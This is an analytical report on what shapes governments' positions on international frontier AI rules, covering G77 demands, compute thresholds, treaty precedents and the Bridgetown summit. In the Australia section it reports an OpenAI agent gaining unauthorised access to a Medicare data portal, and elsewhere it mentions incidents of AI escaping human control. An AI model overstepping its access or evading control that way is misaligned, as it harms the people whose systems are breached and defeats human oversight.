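But rules are only a small part of what decides whether poorer countries gain from AI. A country without reliable electricity, for example, would gain little from the absence of an AI treaty. When Uruguay's delegation spoke for the G77 again at the Global Dialogue in July, it said developing countries need "infrastructure, capacities, financing, technology and policy space" to benefit. Of these, only policy space, a government's freedom to choose its own economic policies, has much to do with rules.

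Poorer countries may also suffer more from the harms that rules could prevent. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to emergencies such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

How much a rule would hold back development depends largely on which products it covers. Mandatory tests for every AI product would burden a start-up in Nairobi directly. Tests for frontier models alone would affect it only by delaying releases or raising prices, and if a release were delayed by three months, the start-up could keep using the previous model.

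### Rules could lock in the leaders' advantage

A few countries and companies lead in AI. If they also write the rules, they will probably choose rules that the leading companies can meet but newcomers cannot. Treaties are hard to change, so newcomers would stay behind.

American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%, according to an analysis by the think tank RAND, cited by the research and advocacy group Third World Network. These figures leave out models that companies download and run themselves, so they probably understate the use of Chinese models. Two networks of civil society groups put American and Chinese companies' combined share of AI data-centre capacity at over 90%, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

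Many countries have also been left out of the talks. António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Three months before the Dialogue, Uruguay's delegation asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend, according to the G77 record.

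India makes this argument on its own behalf. According to its Permanent Mission to the UN, India told the UN after hosting the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that developing countries should help shape global AI governance and be "not merely consumers of AI technologies". In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, objected to leaving decisions to "a handful of large economies alone".

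These are arguments for having a say in the rules rather than for having no rules. Without common rules, the leading companies decide which models to release, where, and on what terms. Their home governments can overrule them, as the Trump administration did with its June ban on foreign users.

Whether a limit locks in a lead also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company can train models at ten times the scale of its nearest foreign rival. A cap on scale that applies to both holds the leader back while the rival catches up. A licence granted only to companies with a record of safe frontier development protects the lead, because the rival cannot build up such a record without a licence.

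China complicates this argument because it speaks alongside the developing countries but is home to some of the leading AI companies. In May, Uruguay's delegation described the few countries and corporations that control AI as "mainly from the North". The civil society networks blamed Chinese companies as well as American ones.

### Rules could intrude on sovereignty

The sovereignty argument starts from the principle that each state decides what happens on its own territory. International rules would let outsiders influence or overrule those decisions, for example by sending inspectors to data centres. On this view, a state that values self-government should refuse such rules, or accept only those that leave the final decision to national authorities.

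Governments that cite sovereignty reach very different conclusions. When the UN voted on its scientific panel in February 2026, the American representative objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind", the United Nations recorded. At the same meeting, Uruguay's delegation, presenting the Group of 77's position, spoke of an "urgent need for comprehensive international frameworks" that would uphold national sovereignty, according to the group's text.

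China defines digital sovereignty differently. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, described it as the right to "independently choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). That definition suits China as an exporter whose customers face American pressure to buy elsewhere, but it gives no reason to oppose safety rules that apply equally to Chinese and American products.

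The usual reply is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and that states often accept inspection so that others will too. This reply is weaker if countries must join to get access to the best models, because a poor country may have little choice. A stronger reply is that dependence on foreign companies already limits self-government. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* reports that Serbia made a similar point in New Delhi, describing sovereignty as managing citizens' data, regulating algorithms and building enough expertise at home to avoid relying on foreign powers. Inspectors would also have little to examine in a country with no frontier developer.

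### Is the objection to limits or to exclusion?

In its strongest statements, the Group of 77 favoured more than voluntary rules. Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the group, said on 8 May that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." It also asked for safeguards against discrimination, bias and exclusion, so it seems to have been more concerned with harmful uses of AI than with the power of frontier models. On 13 May, it asked for stronger accountability for technology companies under national and international law. It neither asked for nor rejected a cap on frontier models or foreign inspectors in these speeches.

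The group could well oppose a rule that kept the most dangerous models from public release or allowed only trusted buyers to use them. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with its demand for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to data, computing resources and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other developers build products. The group also objects to measures that restrict the flow of technology.

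African governments have treated regulation as part of development. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 combines plans for investment, skills and computing infrastructure with plans to reduce AI's risks. It is mainly a programme for African governments, so it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a treaty on frontier AI.

Brazil objects to concentrated power. According to Digital Watch, it warned in New Delhi that a few countries hold most of the world's computing capacity and asked for multilateral, inclusive governance. President Lula's demand at the UN to regulate large technology companies fits that position.

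In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role and defended digital sovereignty and the right to development. In September, their foreign ministers called for AI governance under the UN with meaningful participation by developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). Those demands concern who makes the rules and could be met with either strict or weak ones.

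China has put most of its diplomatic effort into capacity-building. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. In Geneva, Jia called China a "pioneer" in capacity-building and asked other governments to focus on it. Offering training and infrastructure addresses the complaint about missing capacity and also wins China customers and allies.

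India comes closest to resisting binding rules themselves. The declaration from its New Delhi summit promised cooperation through "voluntary and non-binding guidelines", according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) called the declaration a bold start with "gaping silences". India also wants the UN's scientific panel to stay out of "policy prescription".

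At the Global Dialogue, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said that for the Global South to take part meaningfully, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps that exist today", according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. If "first" means that strict rules must wait until those gaps have closed, the rules could be delayed for decades. But Singh also called the UN the right place to reach consensus, and IANS's *India remains committed to shaping an AI future that is safe* (2026) reported that he wanted governance to preserve human oversight and prevent misuse. The government's caution does not seem to come from voters, since Indians, like Brazilians and South Africans, preferred international rules to national ones in the seven-country experiment.

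Support for the September call suggests that other governments see development and safety as compatible. Global Issues reported that five members of the Group of 77 signed the call at its launch, and that by 20 November the total number of signatories had grown from 20 countries to 32, plus the European Commission.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 people, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company leaders, heads of national AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were due to take part. The programme included a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, but did not cover military uses of AI or provide for a negotiated agreement.

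Guterres asked governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country apply these measures.

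The framework would not itself create binding limits. Three days earlier, Gill had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. At the closing press conference, a reporter asked whether small states also need enforceable rules, according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026).

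Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, did want some enforceable rights. In a public conversation with Guterres, she agreed when an interviewer asked whether a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether the Barbadian government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said of the power to stop using a product.

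A country of fewer than 300,000 people has little power to dictate terms to a frontier developer. A group of countries would have more, and Caribbean leaders have agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach to AI. President Macron suggested similar pressure, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. For Mottley, then, international rules could give a small state more control over its own affairs, contrary to the sovereignty objection.

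The participants asked for both safety and computing power. Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. The summit's published text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity.

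Combining the two demands makes practical sense. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. In a brief released the day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel recommended that countries test models in their own languages to find such failures. Testing takes computing power and trained people, so a regional pool of GPUs could make AI safer as well as help local companies.

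Others at the summit also wanted both. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he wanted it to spread faster in the Global South, where Microsoft has a commercial interest. Finland's communications ministry saw the main message as human-centred, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

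The summit is fairly good evidence that the demands are compatible, but weaker evidence that governments would accept limits. Most attendees were already concerned about AI safety, and nobody had to choose between a limit on frontier models and a subsidy for chips. Funding is also uncertain. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with a target of $3 billion. Divided equally among about 130 developing countries, that would be roughly $23 million each.

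### A rule for the largest developers only

Differentiated obligations are duties that vary among parties to the same agreement, depending on their wealth, capabilities or share of responsibility for the problem. The simplest version for frontier AI would bind only developers that train models using more than a set amount of computation.

Suppose a treaty applied to any developer that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. An Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs

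10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

A developer would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips to reach the threshold in three months. The table compares three groups of chips, assuming every chip is as fast as an H100 and each group is used for a single model. The first and third group sizes are invented. The second is the number of GPUs India reported in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch.

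| Group of chips | Number | Operations in 90 days | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regional pool | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| India's shared GPUs | 38,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |
| Large company's cluster | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 620% |

The regional pool would need almost eight years to reach the threshold, so a group of Caribbean or West African states could build such a pool without coming under the rule. India could reach the threshold only by giving about 85% of its chips to one project for three months. In practice, many users share those chips, and some are slower than an H100. Still, India is close enough to the threshold to care where it is set and who can change it.

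Today the rule would bind companies in the United States and probably in China. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the rule would probably also cover Mistral in France. Most members of the Group of 77 have no developer near either threshold, but the rule could still affect them as customers if they had to wait longer or pay more for new models.

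A fixed threshold would not stay fair or effective for long. Developers in more countries will cross it as chips get cheaper, and better training methods will let developers build dangerous models below it. Someone would have to revise the threshold, and if only the leading states could do so, other states would again fear lock-in.

### What climate and nuclear treaties suggest

The 1992 UN climate convention recognises "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding emission targets, while developing countries, including China, did not. That helped to bring developing countries in, but it kept the United States from ratifying the protocol. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country instead sets its own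 target, and rich countries are expected to help pay.

Promised help can be slow and small. After floods in Nepal in August 2026, the UN's fund for climate losses set aside $20 million, less than 1% of the estimated cost of recovery, according to Verum Signal. This year's climate conference collapsed the day before the Bridgetown summit. A government that accepts AI rules in exchange for future computing power has reason to ask at the start for the chips or a binding schedule for delivering them.

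The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. It gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and its members later created a fund to cover those countries' extra costs. Every UN member has joined. But companies had substitutes for many of those chemicals, and frontier AI has no comparable substitute.

The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promise to pursue disarmament negotiations, though the five still have their weapons. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory, which makes its suspicion of rules written by the leading AI powers easier to understand.

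A computing threshold would restrict the companies that already have the most powerful AI, whereas the nuclear treaty mainly restricts states without nuclear weapons. The threshold would resemble the treaty only if existing frontier developers could continue while newcomers had to stop.

### The American argument is about staying ahead

When American officials argue that rules would hold back growth, they are defending their country's lead in AI. Neither Trump in September nor his representative at the February vote asked for computing power, training or more time to comply. The United States already has those advantages, and it restricts exports of advanced chips to keep China from gaining them. The Group of 77 complains about such restrictions on technology flows.

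Shared computing power, a vote on the rules and lighter duties for poorer countries would meet most of the Group of 77's stated demands, but an American administration worried about China would gain nothing from them. Lighter duties for all developing countries could even exempt China, as they did under the Kyoto Protocol. A computing threshold would avoid that problem by binding Chinese and American developers alike, though American officials might still doubt that inspectors could detect Chinese cheating. Even with perfect inspection, a cap that both countries obeyed would give Chinese companies time to catch up, and an administration that wanted to stay ahead would have enough reason to refuse it.

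## What explains government positions better than public mood?

A government's position on frontier AI is explained better by how much limits would hurt the country's own AI developers, and by who leads the government, than by public mood. The potential harm to developers helps explain why neither the United States nor China has offered to cap its companies' models. A change of president explains the sharpest reversal so far, which happened in the United States while the level of public worry did not change. Alliances and regulatory tradition explain less. Public mood could still decide the position of countries where the benefits and drawbacks of limits are nearly equal.

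### A model from environmental treaties

In 1994, the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a model to predict which states push for environmental treaties and which resist them. The model, as they summarised it in *National Self-interest* (2002), sorts states by how much damage they suffer from a kind of pollution (ecological vulnerability) and how much they would have to spend to reduce it (abatement costs).

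| | Low abatement costs | High abatement costs |
|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher | Intermediate |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander | Dragger |

In the model, pushers are countries that suffer a lot from a problem and can fix it cheaply, so they ask for the strictest rules. Draggers suffer little and would pay a lot to fix it, so they want the weakest rules. Bystanders have little to gain or lose from a treaty, while intermediates have a lot to gain and a lot to lose, and both should take positions somewhere in the middle.

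States can change category. Cheaper technology lowers abatement costs, which makes draggers and intermediates more willing to accept strict rules. Countries that can sell the technology have another reason to want those rules.

The model has a mixed record. It largely predicted how states behaved in the negotiations over the ozone layer. It explained only the pushers' behaviour on the European agreement to cut sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, because most other states did little whatever their category. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also describe a 1995 test on climate policy, in which 11 of 24 countries acted as predicted. With three possible predictions, random guessing would have been right for 8 countries on average, and for 11 or more about one time in seven.

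### Six governments in the grid

For frontier AI, vulnerability means exposure to harm from the models, such as cyberattacks by AI agents. Abatement cost means what a country would lose if developers had to slow down, admit inspectors or withhold a model. Most of that loss would fall on the United States and China, whose companies would lose sales and whose governments would risk losing a military and economic lead. Norway would lose little more than early use of better models.

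Countries without leading AI developers also face a risk that has no close parallel in pollution. According to Uppsala University (2026), they must choose between adopting foreign frontier systems, which the states that control them could withhold, and limiting adoption, which could leave them irreversibly behind. Rules that guaranteed access would make it less dangerous to depend on foreign systems, so these countries have an economic reason to want rules as well as a safety reason.

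The ratings below are rough judgements. Exposure counts as high where the state and the economy rely heavily on digital services, and cost counts as high where a country has frontier developers or laboratories.

| Government | Exposure | Cost of limits | Predicted role | Position in late 2026 | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | High | Low | Pusher | Started the September call | Yes |
| Australia | High | Low | Pusher | Signed the September call | Yes |
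| United Kingdom | High | High | Intermediate | Wants a G20 agreement; did not sign the September call at its launch | Yes |
| China | High | High | Intermediate | Supports UN oversight; offers no cap on its models | Yes |
| Kenya | Low | Low | Bystander | Signed the September call | No |
| United States | High | High | Intermediate | Rejects global control | No |

Britain's rating is debatable. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, so a cap would hurt Britain less than the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A rule that required independent tests everywhere would make that expertise more valuable.

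Kenya may have signed the September call because of its request that every region have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which would be worth more to Kenya than to Germany. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta argue that payments can change a state's preferences, and work best when they are small for the donor and large for the recipient. Nobody has promised money for the call's request, however, so Kenya could at most have hoped for payment.

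The American case is a more serious problem for the model. It could fit if the model counted only the danger that a government perceives, a refinement Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept. President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI safety as a "hoax", and in the model a government that sees little danger and faces high costs is a dragger. But this makes the president's beliefs part of the explanation. It also does not account for his predecessor, who had the same companies to protect and took a different position.

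Three features of AI make the grid less reliable than it is for pollution. First, exposure may vary little between countries, since a model that escaped human control could threaten all of them, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their categories become less robust when countries differ little. Second, the cost of a limit to the United States depends on whether China obeys it, whereas a power station's filter costs the same whatever the neighbours do. Third, limits can become more costly to a country if its AI industry succeeds. Uppsala University proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. The grid implies that Canada, Germany and the Netherlands would become less keen on limits if they did so.

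### Counting the signatures

The table roughly compares several explanations by counting the September call's first signatories. "Near the frontier" means that a country has a developer close to or above the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, which probably describes only the United States, China and France. The NATO row excludes the United States. The last two columns cover only the 32 countries in Ipsos's 2026 survey, because public mood is known only for those countries.

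| Characteristic | Signed, UN members with it | Signed, UN members without it | Signed, Ipsos countries with it | Signed, Ipsos countries without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer near the frontier | 0 of 3 | 20 of 190 (11%) | 0 of 3 | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| NATO ally of the United States | 11 of 31 (35%) | 9 of 161 (6%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| EU member | 8 of 27 (30%) | 12 of 166 (7%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
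| Nordic or Baltic state | 6 of 8 (75%) | 14 of 185 (8%) | 0 of 1 | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Most adults nervous about AI products | – | – | 6 of 14 (43%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

None of the three countries near the AI frontier signed, which fits the explanation that governments with frontier developers to protect have more to lose by signing. But if 20 of the UN's 193 members had signed at random, all three would have been missing 72% of the time, so their absence adds almost no evidence beyond the reasons their governments have given. At least 170 governments with no frontier developer to protect did not sign either, so having little to lose may make it possible for a government to sign, but something else has to prompt it to do so.

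Among the countries Ipsos surveyed, having a nervous majority is at least as closely associated with signing as being in an alliance or the EU. Alliances and EU membership look like strong predictors across the whole UN, but much of that apparent strength comes from the many small and poor states Ipsos didn't survey, few of which had any part in the call. The signatures therefore don't seem to justify ranking public mood below alliances or regulation.

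### Allies that went their own way

NATO members were about six times as likely as other countries to sign a call that the US government plainly disliked, which suggests that America's allies did not take their position from Washington. They had already disagreed with Washington in February, when the EU and 15 other governments jointly welcomed the UN's scientific panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

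Close ties between the signatory governments explain more than public mood does. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states signed, including Norway and Finland, whose leaders, Støre and Stubb, started the call. Among NATO's other members, excluding the United States, 5 of 23 signed. The eight Nordic and Baltic governments meet often and share a security problem in Russia, but their leaders were also the easiest for Støre and Stubb to reach by phone.

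Close ties with the United States may have mattered more in Britain. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, former cabinet minister Darren Jones said the government will want to stay "in lock step" with Washington, partly because the AI Security Institute gives Britain special access to American models. But Jones saw no reason not to sign the call, and thought Britain could offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply it. Australia also relies on the United States for its security, but its prime minister signed.

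### Regulation at home and type of government

The AI Act already requires companies to do much of what the September call proposes, so EU governments would have given up little by signing. Common international rules would also reduce any disadvantage European companies face from stricter rules at home. But the Act applies in all 27 member states, and 19 of them did not sign at the launch, so it cannot explain why the Netherlands signed and Belgium did not.

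Regulatory tradition describes the large powers better. Lundgren and Tallberg characterise the EU's approach as precaution, public authority and international cooperation, the American approach as innovation and market-led governance, and the Chinese approach as state-led development under central political control. In their seven-country experiment, the EU's approach came closest to what people wanted. The American approach was furthest from it, even among Americans, so the US government is unlikely to have arrived at its position simply by following voters.

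One possible reason for such a gap is that, in their experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did. Most ministers and senior officials belong to that group. But the two groups did not differ significantly on national and international rules, so their different views on safety cannot explain why a government opposes a treaty.

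A country's type of government predicts very little about its position on global AI rules. If elections forced leaders to act on public worry, democracies would be the ones asking for limits. The September signatories do include many democracies, but also Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, where voters cannot remove the government. Neither of the two leading AI powers, one a democracy and the other a one-party state, offers to restrict its own models. On autonomous weapons, two democracies, the United States and Israel, voted with Russia, Belarus and North Korea in October 2026.

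### What companies want

A few well-placed opponents can outweigh a large but unorganised majority. *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* (Downie, 2020), a study of American climate diplomacy in the 1990s, draws on the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea of negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other abroad while answering to groups at home, including their own agencies, and a coalition at home can veto a deal. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators are enough to block a treaty, so a company or government department that opposes an AI treaty can try to stop it without changing public opinion about AI.

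The American government does not simply adopt its AI companies' positions, however. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. An administration that served only AI developers would probably not have imposed controls that led one of them to do this. The same article describes a July 2026 letter requesting tools, built through international coordination, to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

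Companies have reason to prefer a verified rule for everyone over pausing alone, since a company that paused by itself would lose customers to those that carried on. Such a rule would remove that risk within the United States, but companies would still fear losing ground to China, a fear the White House shares.

In Britain, people in the AI industry seem to have encouraged the government to act. Burnham told MPs that he had picked up from some in the AI laboratories "that intervention is needed" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). His officials had also threatened developers with legislation to make them more transparent.

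### The United States changed course without a change in mood

Following one country over time is a cleaner test than comparing many. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). If public mood drove policy, the US government should have moved towards international rules over that period.

For a while, the US government may have been responding to public worry about AI. Nearly all of the rise in worry came early, and by August 2023 Pew had already found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. That November, the United States signed the Bletchley declaration. In March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was adopted by consensus, and in September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

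US policy then reversed, while public worry about AI stayed level. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. Three weeks later, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. By September 2026, Trump was rejecting any global control of AI, although the share of Americans worried about AI was the same as three years earlier.

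The new president's views explain the timing better than events do. The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, six months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, inexpensive model on the day of the inauguration. The release could otherwise explain the timing, because it made China's competition look closer and limits on American companies look more damaging.

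The difference between the two presidents is easy to exaggerate. Neither of the 2024 texts limits frontier models. Biden never offered to let foreign inspectors into American laboratories, and his administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The change of president explains why the United States stopped cooperating on declarations and UN bodies. The cost to American companies more plausibly explains why neither president proposed a treaty to restrict them.

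### Three British prime ministers

Britain's record looks erratic until it is set beside the American one.

| Date | Decision | United States | United Kingdom | British prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Signed | Signed | Rishi Sunak |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Signed | Signed | Keir Starmer |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Refused | Keir Starmer |
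| February 2026 | UN scientific panel | Voted against | Supported | Keir Starmer |
| September 2026 | Norwegian and Finnish call | Did not sign | Did not sign at launch | Andy Burnham |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Did not sign | Signed | Andy Burnham |

Britain and the United States took the same side on four of the six occasions. British officials said they refused to sign the Paris text in 2025 because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. But Britain had signed a treaty alongside the Biden administration five months earlier, under the same prime minister, so the change of administration in Washington fits the timing better than a change in British leadership or opinion. Britain does not always follow the United States, as its support for the UN panel and the Paris Call shows.

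Burnham, who had been in office for about four months by early December, has tried to work with both sides. He told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" and seek "a single set of global principles and standards". He promised his plan for the G20 would bring in other initiatives, including Norway's. Hits Radio reported that critics at home still faulted him for not signing the call.

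By 30 November his tone was more urgent. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for G20 leaders to agree at their November 2027 summit, with four aims:

- People keep control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
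- Developers build AI for good uses and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

In the transcript, Burnham attributed his intervention to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with the laboratories and other leaders. The institute had written to him in a letter he received the day before, saying that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. He also credited Sunak, a Conservative, with setting up the institute, so one prime minister's investment shaped the beliefs of another from a rival party.

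A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had added to the pressure. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, although the investigation was still under way. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months. The attack, the letter and the calls to laboratories came so close together that nobody outside his office can say which mattered most.

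Burnham's order of priorities does not look like a response to voters. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, there is no timetable for an AI bill, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before further national law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government that mainly wanted to reassure a worried public could have passed a domestic law without international agreement. Waiting makes more sense if ministers fear that strict rules in Britain alone would drive developers away or achieve little.

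The plan depends heavily on other governments. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. Burnham seems to have had that in mind when he used the word "guardrails" before the committee and noted that it was Trump's term.

### Australia signed before the public knew

In June 2026, an AI agent built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company told the government on 10 September. Finland's president published the September call on the 21st, with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's name on it. Albanese revealed the breach two days later in New York.

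Public anger about the breach therefore cannot explain his signature. His own knowledge of the breach might explain it, since officials had known for 11 days, but it is not clear when they told him. The breach may have made little difference, because Australia had already signed the declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and in Paris in 2025. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) similarly treats the breach as strengthening a campaign that was already under way.

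Once the breach was public, Albanese used it to his advantage. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described it in his UN speech and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay. The agent reached only aggregated medical statistics, not any individual's records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (Xinhua, 2026). A government taskforce will examine whether the agent's actions broke Australian law and whether that law is adequate.

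Australia is a weak test of whether public mood explains government positions, because two other factors also predict its signature. Its public was already among the most worried about AI in the world in 2025, but the country also has no frontier AI developer for global rules to restrict, and its government has consistently backed international declarations on AI.

### When public mood could matter

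A simple rule shows where voters could make a difference. Suppose that a government supports a limit if the harm it avoids (H) plus the political gain from pleasing worried voters (V) exceeds the cost (C):

H + V > C

The table uses invented units, with the same harm and the same voters in each country.

| Invented country | H | V | C | Supports the limit without voters' pressure? | With it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
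| No AI developers | 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Some AI laboratories | 5 | 2 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Leading AI power | 5 | 2 | 20 | No | No |

Voters change the outcome only in the middle row, where harm and cost are close. On this reasoning, Britain and France are better places to look for the influence of public mood than Norway or the United States. The political gain is also larger when an election is near and AI could decide votes. In a country with a hopeful public, V could be negative, and the government might then refuse a limit it would otherwise accept.

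Some politicians do appeal to public worry. "I know how worried people are," Burnham told the General Assembly. In the same month Sir Ed Davey, who leads Britain's Liberal Democrats, called for a global treaty to pause work on super-intelligent AI, which gives worried voters another party to support. In March a group of former presidents and prime ministers, Nobel laureates and AI experts asked governments to act with an urgency that reflects "both scientific evidence and public concern", in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). Former leaders no longer need votes, so their appeal is evidence only of what they think should influence governments. A serving prime minister gains from mentioning voters' fears whether or not those fears changed his mind.

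An incident can turn vague public worry into a demand for action. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, after Germans learned how badly acid rain had damaged their own forests. AI has begun to produce comparable events. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed AI's prominence at the Assembly to incidents in which AI escaped human control and to warnings from company insiders. But such events alarm ministers as well as voters, so public opinion may play no part in a policy that follows one.

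Research on climate policy suggests that leaders' own alarm may matter more than public mood. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta cite a 1997 study by Kawashima, who interviewed experts about five industrialised countries. In the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, the experts considered political leaders among the most decisive influences. Those leaders pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the cost or the evidence of damage at home. Their own belief that the problem was severe seems to have driven them more than public concern did.

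### Governments and media also shape opinion

Public worry can follow government policy as well as precede it. On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI was at a "tipping point" and could do significant harm. Two days later, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Many Britons will have thought about AI and their savings together for the first time that week. If a survey next spring finds them more worried, the government's position will appear to match public mood, although the government helped create that mood.

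The media repeat such warnings and can choose which ones. Australians who read about the Medicare breach in September were reading a story that the prime minister had chosen to tell at the UN, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) brought it to readers in the United States. Enthusiasm can spread the same way, particularly in China, where the state promotes AI and controls the news.

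American opinion suggests that leaders have limited influence over how their supporters see AI. Trump has promoted AI more vocally than almost any other head of government, yet Republicans are only slightly less worried about it than Democrats. The gap would probably be much wider if his supporters had taken their view of AI from him.

Pollsters could measure the effect directly when a speech or disclosure comes partway through a survey. People interviewed the day before Burnham's warning and the day after should be alike in most respects, so a jump in worry would be due to the warning or the newspaper coverage of it. The same survey could ask both groups about an international treaty, to find out whether a government that frightens its public also gains support for the rules it wants.
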